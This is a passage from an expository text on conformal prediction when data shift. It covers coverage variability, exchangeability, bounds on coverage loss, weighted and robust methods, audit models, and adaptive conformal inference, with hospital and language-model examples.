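The guarantee also averages over calibration sets, but a hospital usually has only one. If its 99 patients happen to be easy cases, the threshold will be too low for every future patient until someone recalibrates.

The size of this effect has an exact formula if the patients are independent draws from one population and the scores have no ties. Replace each calibration score by the share of the population with a lower score. These shares are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and the hospital's true coverage is the 90th smallest of 99 of them. That quantity follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of

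√(0.9 × 0.1 / 101) ≈ 0.030.

So coverage is typically within about three percentage points of 90%. About one hospital in 17 would have coverage below 85%, even if its patients never changed.

More calibration data narrows the spread in coverage. With 1,000 patients, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates consider that sample size enough for most purposes. If an operator later measures coverage on a small sample, the estimate is noisier still, so an observed 86% does not by itself show a shift.

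### What exchangeability requires

The proof relies on the new score being equally likely to have any rank. This follows if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning their joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered.

Exchangeability is weaker than independence. Suppose a clerk draws 100 records at random from a cabinet of 150 without putting any back. The draws are dependent, because each pneumonia record drawn leaves fewer in the cabinet. But every ordering of the same 100 records is equally likely, so the clerk can calibrate on the first 99 and predict the last. Likewise, patients in an epidemic can all have a raised risk and still be exchangeable, provided the calibration patients and the new patient come from the same epidemic.

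Drift breaks exchangeability because the order of the patients then matters, and the new patient always comes last. Developers can miss this if they shuffle past records before dividing them into calibration and test data, because the shuffle makes the two parts exchangeable. Coverage then comes out close to 90% even if the population changed a great deal over the period.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, showed how coverage can fall below its target when data are not exchangeable. They used electricity prices and demand in two Australian states to predict how much electricity would flow between them over two and a half years. At each of 3,444 time points, the method could use only earlier data. With a 90% target, full conformal prediction covered 85.2% of the outcomes. When the same data were shuffled, it covered 89.9%. Most of the loss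 came from a long stretch in the middle when the flows were noisier, so coverage during that stretch was below the 85.2% average.

Shift can also occur between places. In another experiment, Barber and colleagues imitated an election night on which eastern counties report first. They trained on 1,119 American counties in the Eastern time zone and predicted the change in Democratic votes between 2016 and 2020 in 1,957 counties elsewhere. Coverage was 74.3%.

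### How much coverage a shift can cost

Barber and colleagues also proved a limit on the loss in terms of total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

Let Z be the sequence of n calibration cases followed by the new case, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence after the new case and case i trade places. R(Z) and R(Zⁱ) are the corresponding lists of scores. Then

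coverage ≥ 1 − α − [d(R(Z), R(Z¹)) + … + d(R(Z), R(Zⁿ))] / (n + 1),

where d is the total variation distance. If the data are exchangeable, trading places changes nothing, all the distances are zero and the original guarantee returns. If the cases are independent, each distance is at most twice the distance between the distribution of case i and that of the new case.

For example, suppose the hospital's population drifts slowly, so that the distance from the new patient's distribution grows by 0.001 with each patient further back in time. With 99 calibration patients, the possible loss is at most 9.9 percentage points, and the guarantee falls from 90% to about 80%. With 1,000 patients, the possible loss is 100 points, which leaves no guarantee. Under drift, following the advice to collect 1,000 calibration patients reduces the influence of luck but also brings in older patients, who are less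 like the new one. Barber and colleagues therefore give older cases less weight. A later section explains how reweighting can restore coverage.

A simpler and tighter bound holds for a sudden shift, in which all the calibration cases come from one distribution and the new case comes from another. The calibration data determine the threshold, and the chance that a new score falls below it can differ between the two distributions by at most the distance d between them. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α − d.

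Suppose a model predicts blood pressure with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 10 mmHg. With a large calibration set, the 90% interval is the prediction plus or minus 16.4 mmHg. If the standard deviation doubles to 20 mmHg, this interval extends only 0.82 standard deviations on each side and covers about 59% of patients. The distance between the old and new error distributions is 0.32, so the bound guarantees 58% coverage, close to the actual figure.

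If the errors halved instead, the distance would still be 0.32, but coverage would rise to 99.9%. The bound limits how far coverage can fall but doesn't establish whether it will. Barber and colleagues say nobody can determine the direction of the change in advance without further assumptions.

An operator without labels can't calculate the bound either, because each new score compares the model's prediction with the true answer. In the blood pressure example, the patients' recorded findings and the model's intervals could look exactly the same as before. The operator would need the measured pressures to see that the errors had doubled.

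The distance between the old and new input distributions gives only a lower bound on the distance between the joint distributions of inputs and labels, and the operator needs an upper bound. The two distances are equal under pure covariate shift, but the operator would have to know that the shift was of that kind. A large difference in inputs may also be harmless, for instance if it affects only features that the model ignores. Once labels arrive, counting how often the prediction sets miss the true label is easier than estimating a distance between distributions. Barber and colleagues leave open whether a method could determine from the available data if coverage is likely to hold.

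### Kidney disease in a new hospital population

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) evaluates five standard classifiers for chronic kidney disease using data from 400 patients at a hospital in Vellore, India, 62.5% of whom had the disease. Eniolade trained the models on 279 patients, calibrated the prediction sets on 60 and tested them on the remaining 61. All five models ranked the test patients perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. Four met the 90% coverage target, with coverage of 92% to 98%.

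Eniolade then applied the models to 97 patients from a hospital in Boston. Coverage fell to between 21% and 25%.

This was a stress test rather than a realistic deployment, as Eniolade notes. The Boston records are a public sample for trying out software. Only 23.7% of these patients had the disease, and seven of the model's 24 inputs were missing, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian patients. The models' AUROCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, which is close to chance. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much coverage would fall after a typical change of hospital.

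The Boston results show how a system can fail without appearing less certain. Logistic regression gave every patient exactly one label, and its coverage was 23.7%, the same as the share of patients with the disease, which is what labelling everyone as ill would produce. A doctor would have seen a definite answer for each patient and no sign that about three quarters of the answers were wrong. The gradient-boosting model, XGBoost, produced sets containing 0.47 labels on average, so at least half of them were empty. An operator could have noticed this without knowing any diagnoses.

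Logistic regression had also missed the target in India, with 80% coverage. Eniolade attributes this to the model's poorly calibrated probabilities, but the proof holds for any score, so poor probabilities should have made the sets larger rather than lowered coverage. Chance is a more likely explanation. With 60 calibration patients and 61 test patients, observed coverage has a standard deviation of about five points, so 80% is just within two standard deviations of the expected value.

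### Changed settings, unchanged questions

Coverage can also fail when the population stays the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only a language model's temperature, which sharpens or flattens its probabilities, and its quantization, which stores its numbers less precisely to save memory. Companies often change such settings to cut costs, without retraining the model.

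The researchers tested eight small language models on tasks with a fixed list of possible answers. Four temperatures and three levels of precision gave 12 configurations. In one experiment, they always ran the models at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, but calibrated the prediction sets under each of the 12 configurations in turn, with a target coverage of 90%. The table shows coverage averaged over the eight models for three of the four benchmarks.

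| Benchmark | Same settings for calibration and use | Average over the 11 other calibration settings | Worst calibration setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts into 14 topics) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On the fourth benchmark, which tests commands for mobile phones, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target.

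The proof fails because exchangeable scores must all have the same distribution, and changing the settings gives the new scores a different one. In the extreme case that Doula and Mühlhäuser construct, every calibration score is 0 and every new score is 1, so coverage is zero.

For example, lowering the temperature can push the correct answer out of the prediction set. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.20, so its score is 0.80. If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains the correct answer. Halving the temperature squares the odds, from 1:4 to 1:16, which lowers the probability to 0.06 and raises the score to 0.94. The score is now above the old threshold, so the set excludes the correct answer, even though the model's ranking of the answers hasn't changed. Lower temperatures make the model more confident when it is wrong as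 well as when it is right, and the old threshold doesn't allow for that.

This mechanism fits the finding that low-temperature use was consistently the most sensitive to a mismatch. A change in the other direction can produce coverage above the target. But the effects did not follow a simple order across models and benchmarks, and the study includes no theory that predicts them. With precision kept at 4 bits and mismatched calibration, coverage on DBpedia-14, averaged over the temperatures in use, ranged from 57% for one model to 92% for another.

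An operator who knows which configurations are possible can calibrate under each one and always use the largest threshold. This guarantees 90% coverage in all of those configurations, but it makes the prediction sets larger than necessary in every configuration except the one that needs the largest threshold.

### A premise to test

A critic could say that the conformal guarantee is worthless because it lapses exactly when an operator needs it. A hospital can rely on 90% coverage only as long as nothing changes, and the stated 90% could make its doctors less careful with unfamiliar patients.

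But every method needs some assumption. Barber and colleagues point out that if a new case bears no resemblance to the old data, nothing can guarantee coverage without further assumptions. It matters whether the operator can check the assumption. Conformal prediction requires the new scores to be exchangeable with the calibration scores, and each observed outcome provides evidence about whether they are. It doesn't require the model to be correct or the errors to be normal.

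In the Boston example, the evidence would have come quickly. An operator expects one miss among the first ten patients at a miss rate of 10%, but with coverage near 24%, seven or eight would have been typical. The chance of seven or more is below 1 in 100,000 if the true miss rate is 10%, and still below 1 in 1,000 if an unlucky calibration set has raised that rate to 20%. Eniolade similarly describes the collapse in coverage as an immediate signal that a model is operating outside its valid domain.

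Some violations of exchangeability can be detected before any outcome arrives. The language models lost coverage because they were calibrated under one configuration and run under another. Comparing the two configuration files would have revealed the mismatch.

The critic is still right about the timing, because most checks of the premise need correct answers. In medicine these can take months to arrive, and doctors continue to use the sets in the meantime. A test may also correctly reject exchangeability even though errors have halved and coverage has risen. Total coverage can stay at 90% while the sets leave out the correct answer for everyone in group B. An operator who checks after every patient also has many chances to raise a false alarm, as discussed in the later section on alarms.

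## Restoring coverage by reweighting old data

A hospital can restore the coverage of its prediction sets without any new diagnoses if the mix of patients is all that has changed. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows how to do this with the old calibration scores. Each score is weighted in proportion to its density ratio w, so the kinds of patients who have become more common have more influence on the threshold.

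### Weighted conformal prediction

With 99 calibration patients, the ordinary method gives each of their scores a share of 1/100 and reserves the last 1/100 for the new patient. The weighted method gives calibration patient i the share

w(Xᵢ) / [w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)],

where x stands for the new patient's findings. The new patient's own share is w(x) divided by the same total. Nobody knows the new patient's score, so the method treats it as infinitely high. The threshold is the lowest score at which the shares, added up from the smallest score, reach 1 − α.

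Suppose again that the share of patients over 80 has risen from 10% to 30%. Their density ratio is 3 and everyone else's is 0.78, so a score from a patient over 80 gets almost four times the weight of a younger patient's. If the software makes larger errors on older patients, the threshold rises and the prediction sets grow.

To see why this works, imagine that someone shuffles the 100 records and hides which one is new. Without a shift, each record is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, the probability that the data arose with record i as the new one is

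[p(x₁) × … × p(x₁₀₀)] × [q(xᵢ)/p(xᵢ)] × [chance of all the labels given the inputs].

The first and last factors are the same for every i, so the chance that record i is the new one is proportional to w(xᵢ). The new score therefore falls within the lowest 90% of the total weight with probability at least 90%.

Tibshirani and colleagues prove that coverage on the new population is at least 1 − α for any model and any number of calibration cases. They assume pure covariate shift, because otherwise the last factor would depend on which record is new. They also assume overlap, meaning that any input that can occur now could have occurred before. The statistician also has to know the density ratio, but only up to a constant factor, which cancels out of the shares.

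"Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" tested the weighted method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a coverage target of 90%. The paper created the shift by resampling the test data, so the true ratio of test to training density was known. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases on average, and the weighted method covered 90.8%. When the ratio was estimated from unlabelled data, coverage was 91.0%. The test was favourable because the data had only five inputs and one of the two estimation methods assumed exactly the form of shift used.

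### The price in evidence

Unequal weights waste data. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

n̂ = (Σw)² / Σw²,

which is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give an equally stable threshold. Take 100 calibration patients, 5 with weight 10 and 95 with weight 0.5. The weights add up to 97.5 and their squares to 523.75, so n̂ is 97.5²/523.75, or about 18. With 19 equally weighted patients, true coverage has a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points around the 90% target, compared with 3 points for 99 patients.

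Milder shifts reduce the effective sample size, n̂, by less. If 1,000 calibration patients include 100 over-80s with weight 3 and 900 others with weight 0.78, n̂ is about 690. In the wing experiment, coverage with weights on shifted data varied more from split to split than coverage without a shift. Tibshirani and colleagues then ran the ordinary method on unshifted data with only n̂ calibration points and found almost the same spread, so the smaller effective sample explains the extra variation.

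The new patient's own weight matters too. Suppose the target is 95% and a patient with weight 10 arrives at the hospital with the 100 calibration patients above. This patient accounts for 10/107.5, or 9.3%, of the total weight. The calibration scores together account for only 90.7%, less than the 95% target, so no finite threshold is high enough and the set has to contain every diagnosis. This happens whenever the new patient's share exceeds the permitted miss rate α, here 5%.

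Such a set is useless for choosing a treatment, but it correctly reflects the lack of evidence. Only five of the old patients had a weight of 10, which is too few to support a claim of 95% coverage for a shorter list.

An operator should still count the full sets separately, because a set that contains every label always contains the true one. If the sets for half of all patients list every possible diagnosis, overall coverage can be 90% with only 80% coverage among the rest.

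Weights are also useful when nobody knows the density ratio. For slow drift, Barber and colleagues fix the weights in advance and give older cases less weight. In the earlier example of drift, weighting 1,000 patients equally left no coverage guarantee. If each patient instead gets 5% less weight than the next more recent one, coverage can fall at most 3.8 points below the 90% target, but the effective sample size drops to 39.

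### Estimating the ratio from many inputs

The statistician usually has to estimate the density ratio, typically from the odds r/(1 − r) of a classifier that distinguishes old inputs from new ones.

The method becomes unreliable when there are many inputs, partly because small differences multiply. Suppose a hospital records several independent, normally distributed laboratory values, and each has shifted by half a standard deviation. With d such values and n calibration patients, the effective sample size is about n × e^(−0.25d). For 1,000 patients, that is about 780 with one value, 80 with ten, and seven with twenty. This loss occurs even if the statistician knows the ratio exactly.

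Estimating the weights adds error. With enough inputs, a classifier can separate old from new almost perfectly, perhaps by a detail such as how a new laboratory rounds its results. An r of 0.99 gives a weight of 99 and an r of 0.999 gives a weight of 999, and few datasets are large enough to tell the two apart. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes density-ratio estimation in many dimensions as ill-posed and notes that the error voids the coverage guarantee. However, *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) cites a result that the average loss of coverage is no larger than the average absolute error of the weights.

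Estimated weights can even make coverage worse. In *KMM-CP*, Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) predicted properties of molecules and used the least typical 15% of molecules in each dataset as the new data. They estimated weights from 64 numbers that a neural network computed for each molecule. The table shows the average gap between actual and target coverage, in percentage points, over targets from 50% to 90%.

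| Property | No correction | Classifier weights | Kernel mean matching | Matching, half of the molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes mutations | 16.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Toxicity | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Enters the brain | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| Harms the heart | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Blocks HIV | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

On the HIV data, classifier weights increased the gap from 18.5 to 29.7 points. Kernel mean matching searches for weights directly, without estimating the ratio. It looks for weights that give many smooth functions the same average over the old inputs as over the new ones, and it caps each weight, here at 30. It did better than classifier weights on four of the five datasets.

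For the last column, the method also picked the half of the new molecules that most resembled the old ones and made no prediction for the others. Part of the improvement therefore comes from skipping the hardest cases. That is reasonable in drug discovery, where a chemist can test the remaining molecules in the laboratory. But even on the selected half, coverage for predicting whether a molecule enters the brain was off by 21 points.

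Laghuvarapu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the coverage error. It includes a term proportional to 1/√n̂, where n̂ is the effective sample size. For this term alone to fall to 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, n̂ must be almost 3,900. The theorem explains why a good match and even weights both matter, but few hospitals could use it as a guarantee.

Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, take another route. They learn a threshold h(x) that varies with the input, and they add a penalty that draws a multiple of h, βh, towards the density ratio w. The penalty is the average squared distance between the two, which expands to

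E_old[(βh − w)²] = E_old[β²h²] − 2 E_new[βh] + constant.

The middle term follows because the average of w × h over old inputs equals the average of h over new ones. The unknown ratio now appears only in the constant, so the computer can minimize the rest using unlabelled inputs. With unlimited data, coverage reaches the target if the ratio belongs to the family of functions from which the method chooses h. Otherwise, the shortfall is at most the root-mean-square distance from the ratio to that family. As with multicalibration, somebody has to choose a family that contains the ratio or comes close to it.

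The test used microscope images of cells that had received one of 1,339 genetic treatments. Lighting and cell shape differ between laboratory experiments, so each of 14 experiments served in turn as the new data. The method's coverage differed from the 90% target by 1.56 percentage points on average, compared with 4.03 for classifier weights and 5.36 for ordinary conformal prediction. Its prediction sets were about as large as those of the other methods, so the improvement did not come from listing more treatments.

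### Weights for label shift

Correcting for label shift requires only one weight per label. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) weights each calibration score by the ratio of its label's new frequency to its old frequency. If an epidemic raises the share of patients with pneumonia from 19% to 38%, each pneumonia patient has weight 2 and each other patient has weight 0.62/0.81, or about 0.77. The new patient's weight depends on the candidate diagnosis, so the threshold does too. If the weights are known, coverage is again at least 1 − α.

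The hospital can estimate these weights from unlabelled patients with the method of Lipton, Wang and Smola. Podkopaev and Ramdas expect label shift to be easier to handle than covariate shift because it requires only one weight per diagnosis, however many findings the software uses. With estimated weights, though, their guarantee holds only in the limit as the amount of data grows to infinity. In a test on wine-quality data, prediction sets with estimated weights had slightly lower coverage than those with the true weights, but much better coverage than uncorrected sets.

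A hospital can also avoid weights by calculating a separate threshold for each diagnosis from the patients who had it. Each diagnosis then has at least 90% coverage among the patients who have it, so overall coverage is at least 90% whatever the new frequencies are. This guarantee is exact under label shift, even for small samples. But the sets are often larger, and each diagnosis needs its own calibration patients. At a 90% target, a rare disease with only eight calibration patients would appear in every patient's set.

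### Allowing for the worst case

A group that was very rare in the old data can make the threshold unreliable even if its weight is known. Suppose 0.1% of the old patients and 5% of the new ones have had a transplant. Each transplant patient in the old data then gets a weight of 50. A calibration set of 1,000 old patients contains one transplant patient on average, but it has a 37% chance of containing none and an 8% chance of containing three or more. Three would carry about 14% of the total weight, enough to move the threshold a long way.

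Wang and Goel therefore cap the weights at a chosen value and raise the target coverage by the average weight lost. With a cap of 10, each transplant patient's weight falls from 50 to 10. These patients make up 0.1% of the old population, so the average loss is 0.001 × 40 = 0.04, and the target rises from 90% to 94%. They learn the capped ratio directly instead of estimating the full ratio and then capping it. Their guarantee needs a family of functions that can represent the true ratio.

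One test used wildlife photographs from new camera locations and a coverage target of 80%. Ordinary conformal prediction fell clearly below the target. Weighted prediction was close to it on average with or without a cap, but its coverage varied least from trial to trial with a cap. Caps of 40 and 80 were too loose and led to considerable undercoverage.

If the cap is 1, the target rises by the total variation distance between the old and new input distributions. Under covariate shift, raising the target of an ordinary conformal method by this distance also protects coverage, without weights. Worst-case (distributionally robust) methods apply the same idea to every kind of shift. They choose a threshold high enough for every distribution of scores within a set distance of the old one, so they can be used without identifying what has changed.

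*Robust Validation* (2020) proves that, for many distances, the worst-case threshold is an ordinary quantile of the old scores at a higher level, which depends only on the type of distance, its size and α. For total variation, the new level is 1 − α plus the distance. In the earlier blood pressure example, the 90% interval was the prediction plus or minus 16.4 mmHg. Allowing for a distance of 0.05 widens the margin to 19.6 mmHg, and 0.09 widens it to 25.8. At 0.10, the interval is infinite.

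The type of distance also matters. When the errors doubled in that example, the total variation distance was 0.32, so this method would have given only infinite intervals, although intervals twice as wide would have been enough. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses two settings, one for how far every score may move and one for the share of cases that may change arbitrarily. If every error may grow by up to 2 mmHg and 3% of patients may have any error at all, the interval is the 93% quantile plus 2 mmHg, or ±20.1 mmHg.

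Someone, usually the developer, still has to choose the distance, and the mathematics doesn't determine how large it should be. *Robust Validation* calls the choice a longstanding problem. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that developers can choose the distance by validation or treat it as a setting that balances robustness against interval width. It adds that if they choose by rule of thumb, the guarantee for the actual distribution no longer follows.

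A developer could measure how far the scores shifted between past years or hospitals and use the largest distance, but the next shift may be larger. Unlabelled inputs aren't enough to set the distance, because they don't show whether the errors have changed. Labelled cases from the new population would help, but a hospital with a few hundred of them could simply recalibrate. A worst-case method is therefore most useful when labels are missing and a miss does much more harm than a long list. The hospital's doctors should help choose the distance, since they know how each would affect them.

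In the cell-image experiment, the worst-case method's coverage differed from the 90% target by 5.25 points on average, hardly better than the 5.36 points for ordinary conformal prediction. Coverage above 90% also counts as error here, which penalizes a method designed to be cautious.

### From simulated rubble to real rubble

In *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues (2026) compared several of these repairs on two vision models from a search-and-rescue robot. They adjusted confidences and prediction sets on computer-generated images of a disaster arena, then tested them on photographs of a physical copy of the arena. BCPNN, a brain-inspired network, classified small image patches by terrain, such as grass or gravel, while YOLO labelled individual pixels.

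BCPNN was badly overconfident in the simulation, with an ECE of 0.385, and its ECE on the photographs was 0.403. Because these errors were similar, recalibration on simulated images also worked well on the photographs. Temperature scaling reduced ECE on the photographs to 0.067, and two other methods did about as well.

YOLO's ECE appeared to improve without correction, from 0.448 in the simulation to 0.035 on the photographs. But YOLO labelled only 1% of the pixels in the photographs, down from 6% in the simulation, and 98.5% of the labels that the researchers could check were correct. Temperature scaling reduced confidence sharply because it was fitted to the simulation, where accuracy was 54%. On the photographs, this made YOLO severely underconfident and raised its ECE to 0.642.

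The researchers built prediction sets only for BCPNN. Every set contained all five labels, with both ordinary and weighted conformal prediction and at coverage targets of 80%, 90% and 95%. The nonconformity score added up the model's probabilities from the most likely label down to the correct one. BCPNN put nearly all its probability on one label, so this sum was almost exactly 1 for 87% of the calibration patches, whether the top label was right or wrong. The threshold was therefore 1, so every label was included.

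Argüello Ron and colleagues attribute this to the scores rather than the shift. The evidence supports them, because ordinary conformal prediction produced the same full sets on simulated test images. Reweighting changes how much each score counts, but it can't separate scores that are nearly identical. Flattening the probabilities first helped a little. At a 90% target, the sets then covered 93.0% of the real patches but still contained four of the five labels on average.

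Weighting would have been doubtful even with better scores, because the simulated images and the photographs hardly overlapped. A classifier that used only six colour statistics per image told them apart with an AUROC of 0.999. Yet the calibration weights ranged only from 0.04 to 0.40, so the effective sample size was at least 30% of the calibration set. An operator who checked only the effective sample size would have missed that almost all the old cases were unlike the new ones, because it measures only how evenly the weight is spread over the old cases.

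Adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the target after each hit or miss, was the only method that gave informative sets at all three targets. At the 90% target, it covered 90.7% of the real patches with an average of 3.5 labels per set. But it received the correct label after every prediction, and a robot searching a collapsed building would rarely get those labels.

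## Restoring coverage by feedback from outcomes

After a shift, the hospital can confirm the diagnoses of a random sample of recent patients and recalibrate on them. The sample and the next patients come from the same population, so the conformal guarantee holds again until the next shift. This works for any kind of shift and doesn't require estimating a density ratio. With 200 new diagnoses, coverage is typically within about two percentage points of 90%.

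### Finding where the old model fails

The restored 90% coverage is an average, so it can hide a group for whom the old model has become useless. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) use the new labels to look for such a group. They train an "audit model" on half of the labelled sample to predict whether the old model's top answer is correct, then use the other half to calibrate the prediction sets.

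In one version, the audit model's estimate replaces the old model's confidence. If the old model gives pneumonia a confidence of 0.95 but the audit model estimates that such answers are right 60% of the time, pneumonia gets 0.6 and the other diagnoses share the remaining 0.4. Another version keeps the old scores but varies the threshold with the estimated reliability.

The researchers tested both on simulated data with five possible labels, after a shift that made 10% of cases much harder to predict. The table gives the results with 1,000 new labels. "Hard" cases are those where the old model's top answer had at most a 50% chance of being right.

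| Method | Coverage, all cases | Labels per set, all cases | Coverage, hard cases | Labels per set, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 89.7% | 1.2 | 44.8% | 1.4 |
| Temperature scaling first | 89.6% | 1.4 | 43.3% | 1.5 |
| Retrained model | 89.5% | 2.4 | 67.6% | 2.6 |
| Audit replaces confidence | 90.1% | 1.8 | 84.0% | 3.9 |
| Audit varies threshold | 91.8% | 1.9 | 90.2% | 4.3 |

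All five methods looked fine on overall coverage. But with ordinary conformal prediction or temperature scaling, the hard cases got short lists that left out the right answer more than half the time. Retraining reduced that rate to about a third.

The audit mostly shows where the old model fails and reveals little about the right answer. In a test on photographs in ten classes, 10% of them with badly damaged contrast, ordinary conformal prediction with 500 new labels covered 44% of the least reliable cases. Replacing the confidence raised coverage to 86%, but the prediction sets averaged 8.2 classes, and choosing that many at random would cover 82%. A doctor would still prefer a long list to a short one that omits the right answer.

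Zhou and colleagues also prove a lower bound on coverage among the truly unreliable cases. The bound depends on how well the audit model finds those cases. If they make up 10% of patients and the audit model misclassifies 2% of all patients, the guarantee falls by 1.1 × 0.02/0.10, or 22 percentage points, from 90% to 68%. The audit model is poor when there are few labels, and it gets only half of the labels. The method also assumes a single new population that does not change while the system runs.

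### Adjusting after every outcome

If the population keeps changing, the hospital can correct the sets a little after each patient. This is adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced. The method keeps a working miss rate αₜ and uses it in place of α to set the threshold for patient t. When the diagnosis arrives, errₜ is 1 if the set missed it and 0 if not, and the update is

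αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

The step size γ controls how strongly the method reacts. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises it by 0.001. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the working rate stays level only if one set in ten misses.

The working rate αₜ stays between −γ and 1 + γ. When it falls below 0, the method outputs every possible answer, so it can't miss and the rate rises. When it goes above 1, the method outputs an empty set, so it must miss and the rate falls. A single step can overshoot 0 or 1 by at most γ.

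Now add up the updates for T patients. The intermediate values cancel, leaving

αₜ₌T₊₁ − α₁ = γT × (α − average miss rate).

Dividing by γT gives

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

If α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the numerator is 0.91. After 1,000 patients, the average miss rate is within 9.1 percentage points of the target, and after 10,000 it is within 0.91 points.

The full deviation of 9.1 points can occur only as extra coverage. The limit on excess misses is tighter, because too many misses push the working rate down, and it starts only 0.1 above zero. Over the first 1,000 patients, the miss rate can therefore exceed its target by at most (0.1 + 0.01)/(0.01 × 1,000), or 1.1 points.

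This derivation does not use probability, so it holds for any model and any sequence of patients, even if an adversary chooses each outcome after seeing the prediction set.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock volatility with a 90% coverage target and γ = 0.005, measuring coverage over 500-day windows. With a fixed α, coverage was far from 90% for long stretches on four of the 12 stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis. With the adaptive method, coverage stayed within the range expected if each day's outcome independently had a 90% chance of being covered.

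These results used the error divided by the predicted volatility as the score. With the raw error as the score, coverage varied much more widely, because the typical size of a raw error changes with the market.

In the earlier blood pressure example, the old 90% interval covered 59% of patients after the errors doubled. With γ = 0.01, adaptive conformal inference takes roughly 40 patients to halve the miss rate from 41% to 20%. But to reach 90% coverage with the old calibration scores, it has to use their 99.9% quantile, which corresponds to a working miss rate of 0.001. One miss then lowers the working rate to −0.008, and the next eight or so patients get infinite intervals. The hospital should therefore also replace the old scores with recent ones, so that the working rate can stay near 0.1.

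### A guarantee that can be empty

Those infinite intervals point to a serious objection, which is that the method can meet its coverage target with sets that are mostly useless. The bound gets tighter as γ grows. Suppose γ = 10 and the working rate starts at 0.1. The first patient gets an ordinary set. If it misses the true diagnosis, the rate drops to −8.9 and the next nine patients get every diagnosis. If it hits, the rate jumps to 1.1, the second patient gets an empty set, and the next eight get every diagnosis. The cycle then repeats, so on any data exactly one set in ten misses and nine in ten contain no information.

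A cruder rule uses no model and outputs every label 90% of the time and no label the other 10%. This is the useless software from the discussion of coverage. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, formally state the objection that a method can output only empty or all-inclusive sets and still have long-run coverage of exactly 1 − α. An operator therefore can't judge from the long-run guarantee alone whether the sets are useful.

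In practice, nobody would run the method that way. With a small γ and a decent model, the threshold moves slowly and the sets stay informative, as in the stock data. But the usefulness then comes from the model and the slow drift, which the theorem doesn't cover.

#### Guaranteeing small sets

Srinivas (2025), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*, seeks guarantees on both interval width and coverage, and finds that the two conflict on arbitrary data. The paper compares interval width with that of the narrowest single interval that would have reached the target coverage in hindsight.

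In one of the paper's examples, the target coverage is 50%. Every outcome in the first half of the year lies between 0 and 0.01. In the second half, the outcomes either spread out over the range from 0 to 1 or shrink to between 0 and 0.0001, and the forecaster can't know in advance which will happen. If the forecaster covers the first half and skips the second, the intervals are about 50 times too wide on average if the outcomes shrink. A forecaster who skips the first half has to cover the second to reach the target, and those intervals are also about 50 times too wide on average if the outcomes spread out.

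A method can keep its intervals within a factor μ of the best width if it accepts more misses. Srinivas proves that the number of misses must then be at least log(1/w)/log μ times the target, up to a constant factor, where w is the smallest width that counts. For w = 0.001 and μ = 5, this ratio is about 4. An algorithm nearly achieves this bound.

On exchangeable data the conflict disappears, because an algorithm can match the best width with a coverage shortfall that shrinks to zero. But no single algorithm is optimal for both exchangeable and arbitrary sequences, because protecting against arbitrary sequences causes extra misses even on some stable ones.

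#### Guaranteeing coverage at each threshold

*Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) addresses the hedging directly by requiring 90% coverage among the cases that share each threshold, and also within each group on a chosen list. The crude rule fails the first requirement because its full sets always contain the true outcome and its empty sets never do. The paper's method meets both requirements on adversarial data.

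*The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) extends adaptive conformal inference to groups more simply. Each group has its own number, and a patient's threshold is the sum of the numbers for the patient's groups. After a miss, all of those numbers rise, and after a hit they fall slightly. In the paper's experiments, this method reached the target faster than the method of Bastani and colleagues, but it guarantees coverage only by group, not at each threshold.

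#### Guaranteeing coverage at each moment

The strongest reply so far is probably from Liang and colleagues themselves. For each case, they measure how far the chance of coverage, given everything that has happened before it, is from 90%. They then add up these distances, so too much coverage in one month can no longer offset too little in another. The crude rule has an average distance of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 18 points, although its long-run coverage is exactly 90%.

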